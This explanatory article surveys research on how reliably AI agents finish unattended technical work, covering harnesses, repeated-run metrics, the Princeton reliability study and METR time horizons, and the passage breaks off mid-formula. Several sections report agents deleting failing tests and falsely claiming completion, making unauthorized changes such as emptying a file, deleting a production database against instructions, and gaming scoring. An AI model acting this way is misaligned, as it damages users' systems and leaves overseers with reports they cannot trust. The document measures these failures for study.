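# How reliably AI agents complete technical tasks on their own

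## What it means for an agent to finish a technical task alone

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, that works in a loop. It chooses an action, carries it out with a software tool, reads the result, and repeats these steps until it stops. Software teams now give agents whole technical jobs, such as repairing a broken build, upgrading a library or watching a long computation, and often nobody checks the work until the end. A run is one attempt at one task, from the instruction until the agent stops. A run is unattended if no person acts during it.

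*From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift in evaluation from the quality of a chatbot's answer to whether an agent reaches the intended final state. A chatbot's user reads the answer and can disagree with it, but an agent's user gets changed files and a short message that can describe them incorrectly.

### The loop and the harness

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message or a request to use a tool, for example to run a shell command. If the model requests a tool, the program runs it, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle ends when the model returns a message with no tool request.

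Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes a run in which a model is told to fix the failing tests in one file. On the first turn, the model runs the tests, and three fail. On the second, it reads the source file and the test file. On the third, it edits the source and reruns the tests, which all pass. It then reports the fix, and the run ends because this message contains no tool request. A user can also cap the number of turns, and a cap of two would have stopped this run before the edit.

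The same sentence would have ended the run even if one test were still failing. Anthropic's software returns the code "success" when the model finishes normally, and other codes when the run hits its turn limit, hits its spending limit or stops with an error. A log can therefore show "success" even when the program doesn't work.

The model chooses which command to run, what to change and when to stop calling tools. The software around the model, called the harness, handles the rest. It supplies tools, manages what the model sees, sets limits and determines when a run ends. In *What makes a harness a harness*, de Macedo (2026) argues that a harness needs four parts, and tests each by removing it. Without the loop, the system answers once and stops. Without tools, the model can't read or change anything outside its own text. Without context management, old output fills the context window, the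 limited amount of text a model can read at once. Without a control that works whether or not the model follows instructions, such as a hard limit or an automatic check, nobody can tell whether the agent did what it reported.

The context condition looks too strict. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) tested mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness with one tool and no context management, so a run stops when its history no longer fits. It performed about as well as two full commercial-style products, Claude Code and OpenCode. Liu and Han ran seven models through all three harnesses on repository-repair tasks and, unlike most earlier comparisons, also repeated runs with nothing changed. On the hardest tasks, swapping the harness changed a median of 13% of outcomes, the same as rerunning the same harness. Some pairings of model and harness did matter. OpenCode trailed by 8 to 9 points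 with one model and led by 14 with another. Costs differed between harnesses by under 10% for some models and by a factor of 3 to 4 for another.

The harness can matter much more when the context window is small. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) gave a model a window of only 20,480 tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one) and compared two configurations of one harness. The plain configuration kept the full transcript and stopped when the window filled. The other shortened old tool output and intervened when the model kept repeating a failing command. The model fully solved 43 of 169 tasks with the plain configuration and 72 with the other. With a window of 262,144 tokens, the two configurations had similar results, so much of the gain probably came from runs that would otherwise have filled the window.

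### Closed technical workflows

Whether a task is suitable for an agent to do unattended depends heavily on what people decide beforehand. In a closed technical workflow, someone sets the inputs, the permitted tools and the test of completion before the work begins. The phrase "closed technical workflow" is only a description, and some workflows are more closed than others.

Repairing a build is a fairly clear example of a well-defined task. The agent starts with a repository in a known state and an error log, and its tools are an editor, a compiler and a test runner. The job is finished when the code compiles and the test suite passes. A request to improve a product, by contrast, leaves open which complaints the agent should read and whether it may contact customers or change prices. Nobody can specify in advance what result would show that the work is finished. Anthropic makes a similar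 contrast on a smaller scale, warning that a loop without limits is fine for well-scoped tasks but can run long on a prompt like "improve this codebase".

People can make an open task more closed by setting a numeric target. Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, a guide for Claude Code users, gives the example of raising a homepage's score on Lighthouse, an automated audit of web pages, to 90 or above within five tries. Each time the agent tries to stop, a second model checks the score and sends the agent back to work if it is below 90. The model doing the work therefore no longer decides when to stop. However, the goal has also changed from a better homepage to one that scores 90, which may not be quite what the owner wanted.

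Even an exact test can fail to settle whether an agent finished a task if the specification is ambiguous. *Done Is Not Correct* (Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy G, 2026) had agents write code for mechanical parts from written specifications, then measured every part with geometry software, using 122 automatic checks across 13 tasks. The specification for an L-shaped bracket allowed two readings of the depth of the base, 40 mm or 48 mm. An engineer who graded a sample of 81 parts without seeing the automatic verdicts disagreed with them on 14 parts, 10 of which were brackets.

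Code migration is near the closed end and will be the running example. Suppose a company must move 1,000 test files from one testing library to another. Each file is one task, which is complete when the file's tests pass and cover what they covered before.

Airbnb has done something very like this with about 3,500 files. Covey-Brandt's *Accelerating Large-Scale Test Migration with LLMs* describes how the company moved its tests from a library called Enzyme to React Testing Library. Find-and-replace would not have worked because, as The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* explains, an Enzyme test operates on a single component of a web page, while the newer library operates on the page as the browser displays it, so the whole approach to a test can change. Airbnb's pipeline took each file through fixed stages (rewrite it, make its tests pass, clear the style and type errors). Whenever a stage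 failed, the model received the errors and the latest version of the file and tried again. The first bulk run finished 75% of the files in four hours, and four days of adjusting prompts and scripts brought the total to 97%. Engineers finished the rest, just under 100 files, by hand in another week.

The Airbnb case differs from the 1,000-file example in three ways. Its stages were fixed in code, so the model had less freedom than most agents have. Engineers also rewrote the prompts between runs, eventually including as many as 50 related files. Finally, Covey-Brandt reports that Airbnb kept its overall test coverage, whereas the example requires coverage to be kept in each file. The stricter condition matters because one file can lose a test while overall coverage barely changes.

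### Four ways a run can end

An agent might be asked to migrate a file containing ten tests. If all ten pass after the migration and still test the same behaviour, the agent has completed the task correctly. If it reaches its turn limit with eight passing and two failing, and the harness reports this, the result is an honest stop, which means that the agent or the harness reports that the task is not complete.

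The agent may instead delete the two tests that still fail, see the remaining eight pass, and report that the migration is finished. This is a silent failure, a wrong or incomplete result that somebody reports or accepts as a success. The coverage condition is meant to catch this kind of failure.

The remaining possibility is damage outside the task. The agent might change a setup file that hundreds of other tests share to make the file it is migrating pass. Such damage can accompany any of the other outcomes, including a perfect migration, so a team has to check for it separately.

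A single success rate hides most of this. With Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the smaller models that Rodrigues and colleagues tested, a bare setup (one reply, no loop) produced a correct part in 46% of attempts, and a setup with separate planning, coding and checking roles did so in 41%. But in another 21% of attempts, the bare setup delivered a valid-looking but incorrect part and claimed completion, which the setup with a checker never did.

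At those rates, 1,000 files from the bare setup would include 460 good ones, 210 bad ones that look good and 330 known failures. The checked setup would produce 410 good files and 590 known failures. A team using the bare setup would have 670 files that appear finished, nearly a third of them wrong, with nothing marking which ones. Each rate comes from only 39 attempts, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Reducing silent failures does not have to lower the success rate. The same model reached 62% success with 3% silent failures when the harness rejected any claim of completion until the model had received measurements of its final part.

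The mix of failures also varies with the setting. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, sorted 1,730 failed runs on simulated customer-service tasks by their closing messages. The agent falsely claimed success in 36% of them and admitted failure in 44%; the other 20% were ambiguous. False claims made up almost half of all failures in the airline and retail tasks, but only 3% in the telecom tasks, where a simulated customer could check the state of things independently.

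Changing an agent's harness can change how it fails without making it fail less often. In one group of cases in *From Evidence to Action* (2026), a different harness reduced the share of runs that failed because the agent acted too early from 66% to 29%, but the share that failed because it never acted rose from 1% to 37%, and the overall failure rate barely changed. These two kinds of failure have very different consequences for a team using the agent on a live database.

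Ordinary scoring is most likely to miss damage outside the task, because the task itself may have gone well. In *VeriHarm-Bench*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents harmless requests and tested for both completion and a specific harmful side effect. One request was for a script that would append one file's contents to another and be safe to run twice. The agent met the requirement by emptying the source file, which the user had never asked it to change. The agents completed 95% of tasks, but only 37% without the harm being tested for. Chen and colleagues built and selected the tasks to provoke harm, so the 37% figure doesn't measure how often agents behave well in ordinary work.

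*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) covers email, calendar and ticket handling, again with traps built into the tasks. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 reached the user's goal at nearly the same rate, 87.6% and 88.1%, but DeepSeek made unauthorized changes in 23.9% of its runs and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%. Many of the violations came from ambiguous requests, where the agent should have asked a question first. A closed workflow is supposed to remove that ambiguity, so the figure for unambiguous tasks is probably more relevant. On these tasks, across eleven models, the agent still changed something it shouldn't have in 4.1% of the runs that reached the goal.

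Failures also vary in severity. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that an accuracy score counts a formatting slip and a deleted file as the same failure. Its examples include an assistant from the coding company Replit that deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. An average score also doesn't show whether the same agent would succeed at the same task a second time.

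### Where a person comes in

Under mid-task supervision, a person watches, approves or corrects the agent's steps during the run. Claude Code can work this way, asking for approval before the agent uses any tool that no rule already allows. Its most autonomous setting runs permitted tools without asking, and Anthropic recommends it only for isolated environments where the agent can't affect important systems. Another setting also never asks, but refuses every tool the user hasn't approved in advance, which suits closed workflows where the list of allowed tools already exists.

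In end review, a person inspects the finished result before anyone uses it. In human fallback, a person takes over the task only after the run has stopped or its result has failed a check. Airbnb's last hundred files are a clear case of fallback, in which engineers worked from the model's failed drafts.

Review and fallback both leave the run itself unattended, and teams often combine them. For example, an engineer who rejects a migrated file during review may well repair it on the spot. The workloads differ greatly, though, since reviewing everything in the running example means reading 1,000 files, while fallback alone, at Airbnb's final rate, means taking over about 30.

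That saving depends on the failures being visible. When an agent stops and reports that it could not finish a file, the file goes to an engineer. If it fails without saying so, the faulty work enters the codebase unless a check or a reviewer catches it. A person who arrives after the run has ended cannot prevent the agent from deleting a database, but may be able to restore it.

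## How consistently agents repeat a success

An agent with a 70% success rate might have a 70% chance of completing each task, or it might always complete the same 70% of tasks and always fail the rest. A team would handle these two agents very differently, and can only tell them apart by running the same tasks repeatedly.

### pass@k and pass^k

Two measures summarize repeated runs. pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs at a task succeeds, and pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the probability that all k succeed. Each is an average over the tasks in a test set. When k = 1, both equal the ordinary success rate. As k grows, pass@k never falls and pass^k never rises.

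Code generation researchers already used pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, because someone who can test ten candidate programs needs only one that works. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, for work such as customer service, where every customer who makes the same request should get the right result. In its test, an agent talks to a simulated customer, played by another language model, and uses the database of a shop or an airline. A run succeeds if the database ends up in the one correct state and the agent has given the customer the required information.

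GPT-4o, one of the strongest models of the time, succeeded in about 61% of runs on the shop tasks, but its pass^8, the chance of succeeding in all eight runs of a task, was only about 25%. Pass^8 would have been under 2% if the model had a 61% chance of success on every task. It would have been 61% if the model had always solved the same tasks and failed the rest. Some of the variation between runs also came from the simulated customer, who worded the request differently each time.

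To estimate either measure, a tester runs each task n times, counts the c successes, and looks at every possible group of k runs. Writing C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k runs from n, the estimates for one task are:

- pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)
- pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Suppose an agent migrates one test file five times and succeeds four times. The five runs form ten pairs, and both runs succeeded in six of them, so the estimate of pass^2 is 0.6. Squaring the success rate would give 0.64, but with so few runs, that method gives slightly too high an estimate on average.

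### Two agents that both average 70%

Over five runs, an agent that succeeds with probability 0.7 on every task has a pass^5 of 0.7⁵, or about 0.17, and a pass@5 of 1 − 0.3⁵, or about 0.998. An agent that always succeeds on 70% of tasks and always fails on the rest scores 0.70 on both measures. Every other agent that averages 70% falls between these two on both measures.

The first agent is suited to retries. Of the 1,000 test files in the running example, it would migrate about 700 on the first pass, 210 of the remaining 300 on the second, and so on. After five passes and about 1,425 runs in total, two or three files would be left. Retrying only works if a check identifies the failed files. Without one, the team has 300 bad files scattered at random through the codebase.

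Retries are useless for the second agent. It would migrate 700 files on the first pass, then use 1,200 runs over the next four passes without fixing any of the other 300. Sorting the files in advance can help if those 300 share a visible feature, such as an old plugin. The team can then send them straight to engineers and give the agent only files on which it never fails. Sorting can't help the first agent, because every file is equally hard for it.

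Both agents would finish about 700 files in a single pass, so the team could not tell from one pass which agent it has. It could tell from a second pass over all 1,000 files, because the first agent's result would change on about 420 of them and the second agent's on none.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but is unacceptable as an autonomous system. That seems too strict for work where failures are harmless and a dependable check catches them. If an agent has a 90% chance of succeeding on every file in each pass, and retries only the failures, about one file in 1,000 will remain unfinished after three passes. The argument is much stronger when nothing checks the result, a failed run does damage, or only the first attempt counts. If an agent has to repair the same kind of nightly build five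 nights in a row, with a 70% chance of success each night, it will succeed on all five nights only 17% of the time.

### The Princeton reliability study

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton set out to measure reliability separately from accuracy. They divided reliability into four dimensions, drawing on aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures are dangerous. Consistency is whether an agent behaves the same way under the same conditions. Robustness is whether it keeps working when conditions change. Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches its results. Safety covers whether it follows the rules and how much harm it does when it breaks them. The dimensions are measured by twelve metrics, each running from 0 to 1, and four of the metrics matter most for unattended technical work.

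**Outcome consistency** scores each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the agent's success rate on that task, and averages the scores over all tasks. With five runs, a task scores 1 if every run has the same result, 0.36 if one run differs, and 0.04 if the runs split three to two. The second agent above would score 1, and so would an agent that failed every task every time. The first agent would score 0.16 over very many runs, but about 0.33 over five, because a few runs often agree by luck.

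**Fault robustness** is the agent's accuracy when its tools sometimes fail, divided by its normal accuracy and capped at 1.

**Calibration** measures how closely an agent's confidence matches its success rate. After each run, the agent rates its confidence from 0 to 100. The tester groups runs with similar ratings and finds the gap between average confidence and actual success rate in each group. The tester then averages these gaps, weighted by group size, and subtracts the result from 1.

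**Discrimination** is the share of pairs of one successful and one failed run in which the agent reported higher confidence for the successful run. Random confidence ratings would score 0.5 on average. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help identify which runs failed.

The study used two benchmarks to test 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The first, GAIA, has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. The second is the airline part of *τ-bench*, cut to 26 tasks because other researchers had found errors in 24 of the original 50.

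Rabanser and colleagues ran each agent on every task five times. Where a model allowed it, they set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero. To vary the conditions, they then used GPT-4o to rewrite each instruction five ways in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations. In other tests, they renamed and reformatted the data or made tool calls fail. They also used GPT-4o to read the transcripts and judge whether the agent had broken any rules.

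Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a live dashboard, carries the current scores. These are the results for four of the 15 models, averaged over the two benchmarks:

| | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | Gemini 3.5 Flash (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 46.7% | 71.1% | 80.0% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
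| Fault robustness | 1.00 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Calibration | 0.36 | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Discrimination | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

Across all 15 models, outcome consistency ranged from 0.55 to 0.87. Agents were more consistent in the kinds of action they took (0.77 to 0.90) than in the order they took them (0.58 to 0.78). Differences in order matter little if a test suite judges only the final code, but they make transcripts harder to audit. The cost of a run also varied considerably between attempts, especially on GAIA.

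Calibration improved far more than discrimination. The best agent reached 0.93 on calibration, but no agent scored above 0.75 on discrimination. Gemini 3.5 Flash, the most accurate model, scored 0.54 on discrimination, so its confidence was hardly better than chance at separating its good runs from its bad ones. A team could not use its confidence ratings to decide which results to reject.

Twelve of the 15 agents scored 0.95 or more on fault robustness, but this is weak evidence that they can cope with broken tools. The software made 20% of tool calls fail, then, according to the published pseudocode, retried each failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery, before the agent saw any error. Only about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3) would therefore have failed from the agent's point of view. GPT-5.2 still kept only 62% of its normal accuracy on GAIA, according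 to Princeton's *Benchmark* page for that test, which is a surprisingly large loss for so few faults.

Rewording the instructions did more harm than the tool faults, with scores from 0.76 to 0.96. A closed workflow can largely avoid this problem. For example, a team that migrates 1,000 files can write one instruction, test it, and use it for all of them.

### Does reliability lag behind accuracy?

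Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months in which accuracy rose rapidly. *New Paper*, which announced an earlier version with 14 models, had already called the improvements modest. In that version, the formula for outcome consistency mistakenly gave zero to any task on which even one run differed from the rest. Four readers noticed the error, and the conclusion still held after it was corrected.

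How far reliability lags behind accuracy depends partly on how improvement is measured. Between Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 3.5 Flash, accuracy rose by 63 points and overall reliability by only 0.16, but reliability started at 0.69 on a scale that ends at 1. The newer model closed about three quarters of the older one's gap to a perfect score in accuracy and about half of its gap in reliability. By this measure reliability still lags, but by much less.

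The choice of metric matters because outcome consistency rewards consistent failure as well as consistent success. If an agent's success rate on every task rises from 10% to 50%, its consistency score falls, and the score recovers only as the success rate rises past 50%. Claude 3 Haiku answered only 12.9% of GAIA questions correctly and Gemini 3.5 Flash 79.2%, yet both scored 0.84 on outcome consistency. With five runs per task, that score means that two runs of the same task disagree about 10% of the time. The first run is the one that succeeds in half of those disagreements, so the chance that both runs succeed is the accuracy minus about 5 points, which is 8% for Claude 3 Haiku and 74% for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

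By the same calculation, the chance of two successes in a row on GAIA rose from about 20% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to about 50% for GPT-5.5, even though their outcome consistency scores were nearly the same, at 0.58 and 0.60.

Rabanser and colleagues deliberately kept accuracy out of the metrics because two agents with equal accuracy can fail in quite different ways, as the pair above did, and a measure that simply rose with accuracy would hide this. They also considered the objection that a sufficiently capable model would be reliable anyway, and replied that this is true only near perfect accuracy, which current models are far from reaching on realistic tasks. That is a good reason to report consistency separately, but it doesn't show that an agent's chance of succeeding twice has barely improved. A team needs to know that chance before it leaves an agent alone with a recurring job.

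The overall score also depends on how its parts are weighted. It is a plain average of consistency, predictability and robustness, and outcome consistency is only a third of the consistency score, or one ninth of the total. From Claude 3 Haiku to Gemini 3.5 Flash, consistency and robustness each rose by 0.05, while predictability rose from 0.43 to 0.81. Robustness had little room to improve because it was already 0.92 for the oldest model. A team with an exact test suite may have little use for an agent's confidence ratings, and for that team reliability has improved less than the average suggests. A team that relies on those ratings would see a bigger gain, mostly in calibration.

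The average excludes safety, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% would still have a good average. That is sensible, but it also leaves out one of the clearest improvements. Claude 3 Haiku has a compliance score of 0.359 in Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, which means it broke at least one rule in 64% of tasks. Averaged over both benchmarks, compliance rose from 0.67 for Claude 3 Haiku to 0.99 for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

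The temperature setting may have made some newer models less consistent. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, don't let users set the temperature, so they ran at their defaults while other models ran at zero. The oldest reasoning model in the study dates from December 2024, so the comparison of consistency across generations isn't quite fair. Rabanser and colleagues still found reasoning models more reliable in general.

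Reliability improved moderately on *τ-bench*, where the tools are fixed and the database has one correct final state, but hardly at all on GAIA, where agents have to navigate the open web. On Princeton's *Agent* page, GPT-5.5's consistency score, which covers actions and costs as well as outcomes, was 0.84 on *τ-bench* and 0.61 on GAIA. Neither benchmark consists mainly of closed technical work, and the 26 *τ-bench* airline tasks are a small sample. But build repairs and file migrations have more in common with *τ-bench* than with GAIA, so the *τ-bench* trend is probably the better guide to them.

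*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in technical work. It used four of the Princeton metrics on CORE-Bench, in which an agent receives the code and data behind a scientific paper and must rerun the analysis to answer questions about the results. Five OpenAI models in the Codex harness each attempted the 39 tasks five more times. The average success rate was 93%, and the more accurate agents were also more consistent, both in their results and in the amount of text they processed. At that level of accuracy, agents have little room to be inconsistent, an exception that Rabanser and colleagues had allowed for.

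Predictability did not improve along with it. The agents' average confidence was only 32.1%, and none of them beat random guessing at telling correct runs from incorrect ones. They were less confident after more command-line errors, but the number of these errors was unrelated to whether the run succeeded. On *τ-bench*, by contrast, agents were badly overconfident. It would therefore be risky to assume that an agent's calibration on one kind of work carries over to another.

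Five models from one company, tested in one harness, are also narrow evidence. Rabanser and colleagues likewise used a single harness for each benchmark, but the choice of harness can greatly affect results. Nadgir and colleagues report that the same version of GPT-5.4 solved 95% of the CORE-Bench tasks in Codex and 51% in another harness. A consistency score applies only to the combination of model, harness and task that was tested, and a team that changes any of them needs to measure again.

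### Easy questions, asked many times

The Princeton tests mostly use tasks that are hard for agents. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) instead gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The models gave a single reply without using tools, so these were not agent runs. The test is useful here because it separates repeating the same question from changing it slightly, which *τ-bench* mixes together.

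The questions come in 136 families of four, each with an original and three close variants. The variants change the names, the order of the clauses or the layout, and may change the answer, but they require the same skill. Each model answered every question six times. Kelly and colleagues estimated pass^4 for each question, which is the probability that four replies are all correct, and multiplied the four results in each family to get the probability that all 16 replies are correct.

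The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. On the 16-reply measure they averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Yet all five got at least one of the 16 replies right on every question.

Repeating the same question caused very little of the drop. The top five averaged 96.9% on one try and 95.5% when they had to answer the same question correctly on all four tries. The other ten points or so came from requiring correct answers to all four questions in the family. Much of that is arithmetic, since a model that scores 95.5% on each of four unrelated questions would get all four right only about 83% of the time.

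When given the same question repeatedly, the best models usually either succeed every time or fail every time. GPT-6.2 Astra got at least one of four tries right on 97.9% of questions and all four right on 97.5%, so retries would add almost nothing. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a small and fast model, got at least one right on 83.6% and all four right on 52.6%, so retries could help it a great deal if there were a good way to check its answers. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall on the 16-reply measure came from questions that a model never got right and half from questions that it got right only sometimes.

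Giving a model more time to reason mostly improved its consistency. At low effort, GPT-6.2 Astra still got at least one of four tries right on 97.9% of questions, the same as at higher effort, but its score on the 16-reply measure fell from 92.4% to 74.3%. The effect was strongest on tasks that involve following a procedure with symbols or numbers, where Gemini 4 Carbon scored 97.5% at high effort and 55.1% at low effort. On questions about images, its score barely changed. If a team cuts a coding agent's reasoning budget to save money, it could end up costing the team more, because the agent may still pass a quick trial and then fail more often over many runs.

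The 86% figure is not a failure rate for everyday work. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in their trial group had failed, although 16 of the 18 models they tested came out after they had finished writing the questions. Errors in reading images made up 73% of the wrong answers. On text-only families, the nine best models scored between 83% and 97%, which is probably more relevant to editing code. The test also lacks a human comparison for consistency, because people answered the original questions only once and were not given the variants. They got 90.8% right, below the best models.

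Failures did not cluster by family, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to sort tasks in advance. When one of the 12 best models had any failures in a family, they were all on a single question in 61% to 85% of cases, and the model answered the other three correctly every time. Different models often failed on the same question, too. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, which drew 78 wrong replies out of 108. The other three questions drew only 11 wrong replies between them. If code behaves similarly, the files an agent fails on may look almost identical to files it handles perfectly. A team would then learn more from running the agent once on every file and checking the results than from guessing beforehand which kinds of file are too hard.

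## How success falls as tasks get longer

An agent that migrates one test file well may fail to move a whole application to a new framework, because a longer task gives it more chances to go wrong. Teams usually try agents on short tasks, which are cheap to run and easy to check. They then have to guess how the same agents will do on long tasks, and that depends on how steeply success falls with length.

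### Multiplying the steps

In the simplest model, a task has n steps, all of them necessary, and each succeeds with probability s regardless of what happened before it. The chance of finishing the task is then sⁿ. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right finishes a 10-step task about 90% of the time, but a 100-step task only about 37% of the time. To finish the 100-step task 90% of the time, it would have to get about 99.9% of its steps right.

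Real agents break both assumptions. An error doesn't always end the attempt, because an agent that sees a test fail can read the message and fix the code. If the agent above repairs nine in ten of its errors, only 0.1% of its steps leave an unrepaired error, and its success over 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. The s in the formula must therefore account only for unrepaired errors, which are much harder to observe than errors in general.

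Steps also stop being independent when one early misunderstanding decides the outcome. Suppose an agent misreads its instructions 30% of the time and makes no other mistakes. It succeeds on 70% of tasks whether they have 10 steps or 100. Someone who measured 70% on 10-step tasks and used the formula would calculate a 96.5% success rate per step and forecast 3% for 100-step tasks.

*Beyond pass@1* (2026) tested the formula on 23,392 runs by ten language models. Average success was 76% on short tasks, 60% on medium ones, 51% on long ones and 52% on very long ones. The paper concludes that success falls faster than the formula predicts, and for some models it did. For example, Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of the short tasks but only 22% of the long ones, which were about four times as long. The formula predicts 0.758⁴, or 33%, for the long tasks.

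For the ten-model average, by contrast, the same calculation gives 34% for long tasks, far below the actual 51%. Part of that gap comes from averaging over models of different ability. But a fixed chance of failure per step can't explain why success stopped falling between long and very long tasks.

Long tasks may also differ from short ones in ways other than length. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) reduced this problem by lengthening the same kind of task in stages. On tasks that involve acting in a physical environment, GPT-5-mini's success rate fell from 93% to 41%, 26% and 7%, and Claude 4 Sonnet's from 96% to 26%, 11% and 4%. Each figure is an average of only three runs, which sometimes differed widely, but falls this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

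### A half-life for agents

Steps are hard to count, since one agent may do in five commands what another does in fifty. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, instead measured a task's length by the time a skilled person would need for it. Ord proposed that agents have a constant hazard rate, meaning that an agent that hasn't yet failed is equally likely to fail in each next minute of human time.

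Radioactive atoms decay in this way, and Ord accordingly described each agent by a half-life h, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Its success rate on a task of length t is:

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

To find the longest task on which the agent reaches a success rate p, set S(t) equal to p and solve for t:

t = h × log₂(1/p)

For an agent with a half-life of 4 hours, this gives:

- an 80% horizon of 4 × 0.322 = 1.29 hours, or about 77 minutes
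- a 99% horizon of 4 × 0.0145 = 0.058 hours, or about 3.5 minutes

An agent that completes half of the tasks that take a person four hours would reach a 99% success rate only on tasks that take a few minutes.

The half-life formula agrees with the step model. If a task of length t consists of n equal pieces, each piece succeeds with probability 2^(−t/(nh)), and multiplying the n probabilities together gives 2^(−t/h), whatever the value of n. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

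Ord also used the formula to estimate how long agents would take to go from 50% to 99% success on tasks of a given length. The 99% horizon is about one seventieth of the 50% horizon, so it reaches any given length about six doublings later. Researchers at the time had measured a doubling time of seven months, so the wait would be roughly four years.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Ord's data came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and introduced the time horizon in March 2025. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) explained that it measured task length because agents often seemed to have more trouble stringing actions together than performing any single one.

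METR measures the length of tasks by hiring professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt them as quickly as they can, as its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. These professionals have about five years' experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, a kind of average that reduces the effect of one very slow attempt. Each task typically gets about four human attempts, according to Nguyen and Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026). For 29% of the tasks, METR had too few valid times and used an expert's value instead.

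METR then runs the agent six times on each task, up to a limit on time and on the amount of text it can process. Software and staff look for runs that gamed the scoring, and human reviewers correct the scores. The last step is to fit a logistic curve, which makes the logarithm of the odds of success fall in a straight line as the logarithm of task length rises:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(t)

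The numbers a and b come from the agent's results. Every doubling of task length divides the odds of success by the same factor. If that factor is 2 and the odds are even at 4 hours, they are 2 to 1 at 2 hours and 4 to 1 at 1 hour. Odds of 4 to 1 mean a success rate of 80%, so this agent has a 50% horizon of 4 hours and an 80% horizon of 1 hour.

METR doesn't report a 99% horizon. To measure one, it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and it is hard to design such tasks and time people on them accurately. A few broken tasks could also ruin the result. If the scoring software wrongly rejected correct work on one task in a hundred, even a perfect agent would score only 99%.

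A time horizon measures difficulty, and when agents complete a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do. METR also requires a task to be one connected piece of work, such as debugging a system in which each fix reveals a new problem. By that standard, migrating 1,000 test files is a short task done 1,000 times. If each file takes a person half an hour, an agent with a half-life of 4 hours should migrate about 92% of them correctly in one pass. If the whole migration counted as a single job that fails when any file is wrong, the same agent would have practically no chance of succeeding.

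An agent's chance of success can also differ widely between tasks near its 50% horizon. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR found that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded in all six runs on about a third of the tasks, failed in all six on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each run had been a coin toss, all six would have agreed on only about 3% of tasks. Retries would therefore help with only about a third of the tasks near GPT-5's horizon.

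### Testing the half-life

Ord's constant-hazard curves fitted METR's results for six agents about as well as METR's logistic curves did, with one adjustable number instead of two. A constant hazard did not fit the results for people. People succeeded on about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, so a constant hazard would put their success rate near 6% at 12 hours, but it was still above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the graph might combine people of different ability.

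Comparing an agent's 50% and 80% horizons is a more direct test, because under a constant hazard the 80% horizon must be 0.32 times the 50% horizon. Ord gave both figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and tdko collected METR's figures for GPT-5 and OpenAI's earlier o3 in a comment on the forum LessWrong.

| | 50% horizon | 80% horizon under a constant hazard | 80% horizon measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 19 minutes | 15 minutes |
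| o3 | 92 minutes | 30 minutes | 20 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |

All three agents did worse on short tasks than the formula predicts. Ord considered the gap for Claude 3.7 Sonnet within the margin of error, but three gaps in the same direction are harder to attribute to chance.

In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant hazard. Another researcher had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which adds a second number, k, to the formula:

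S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

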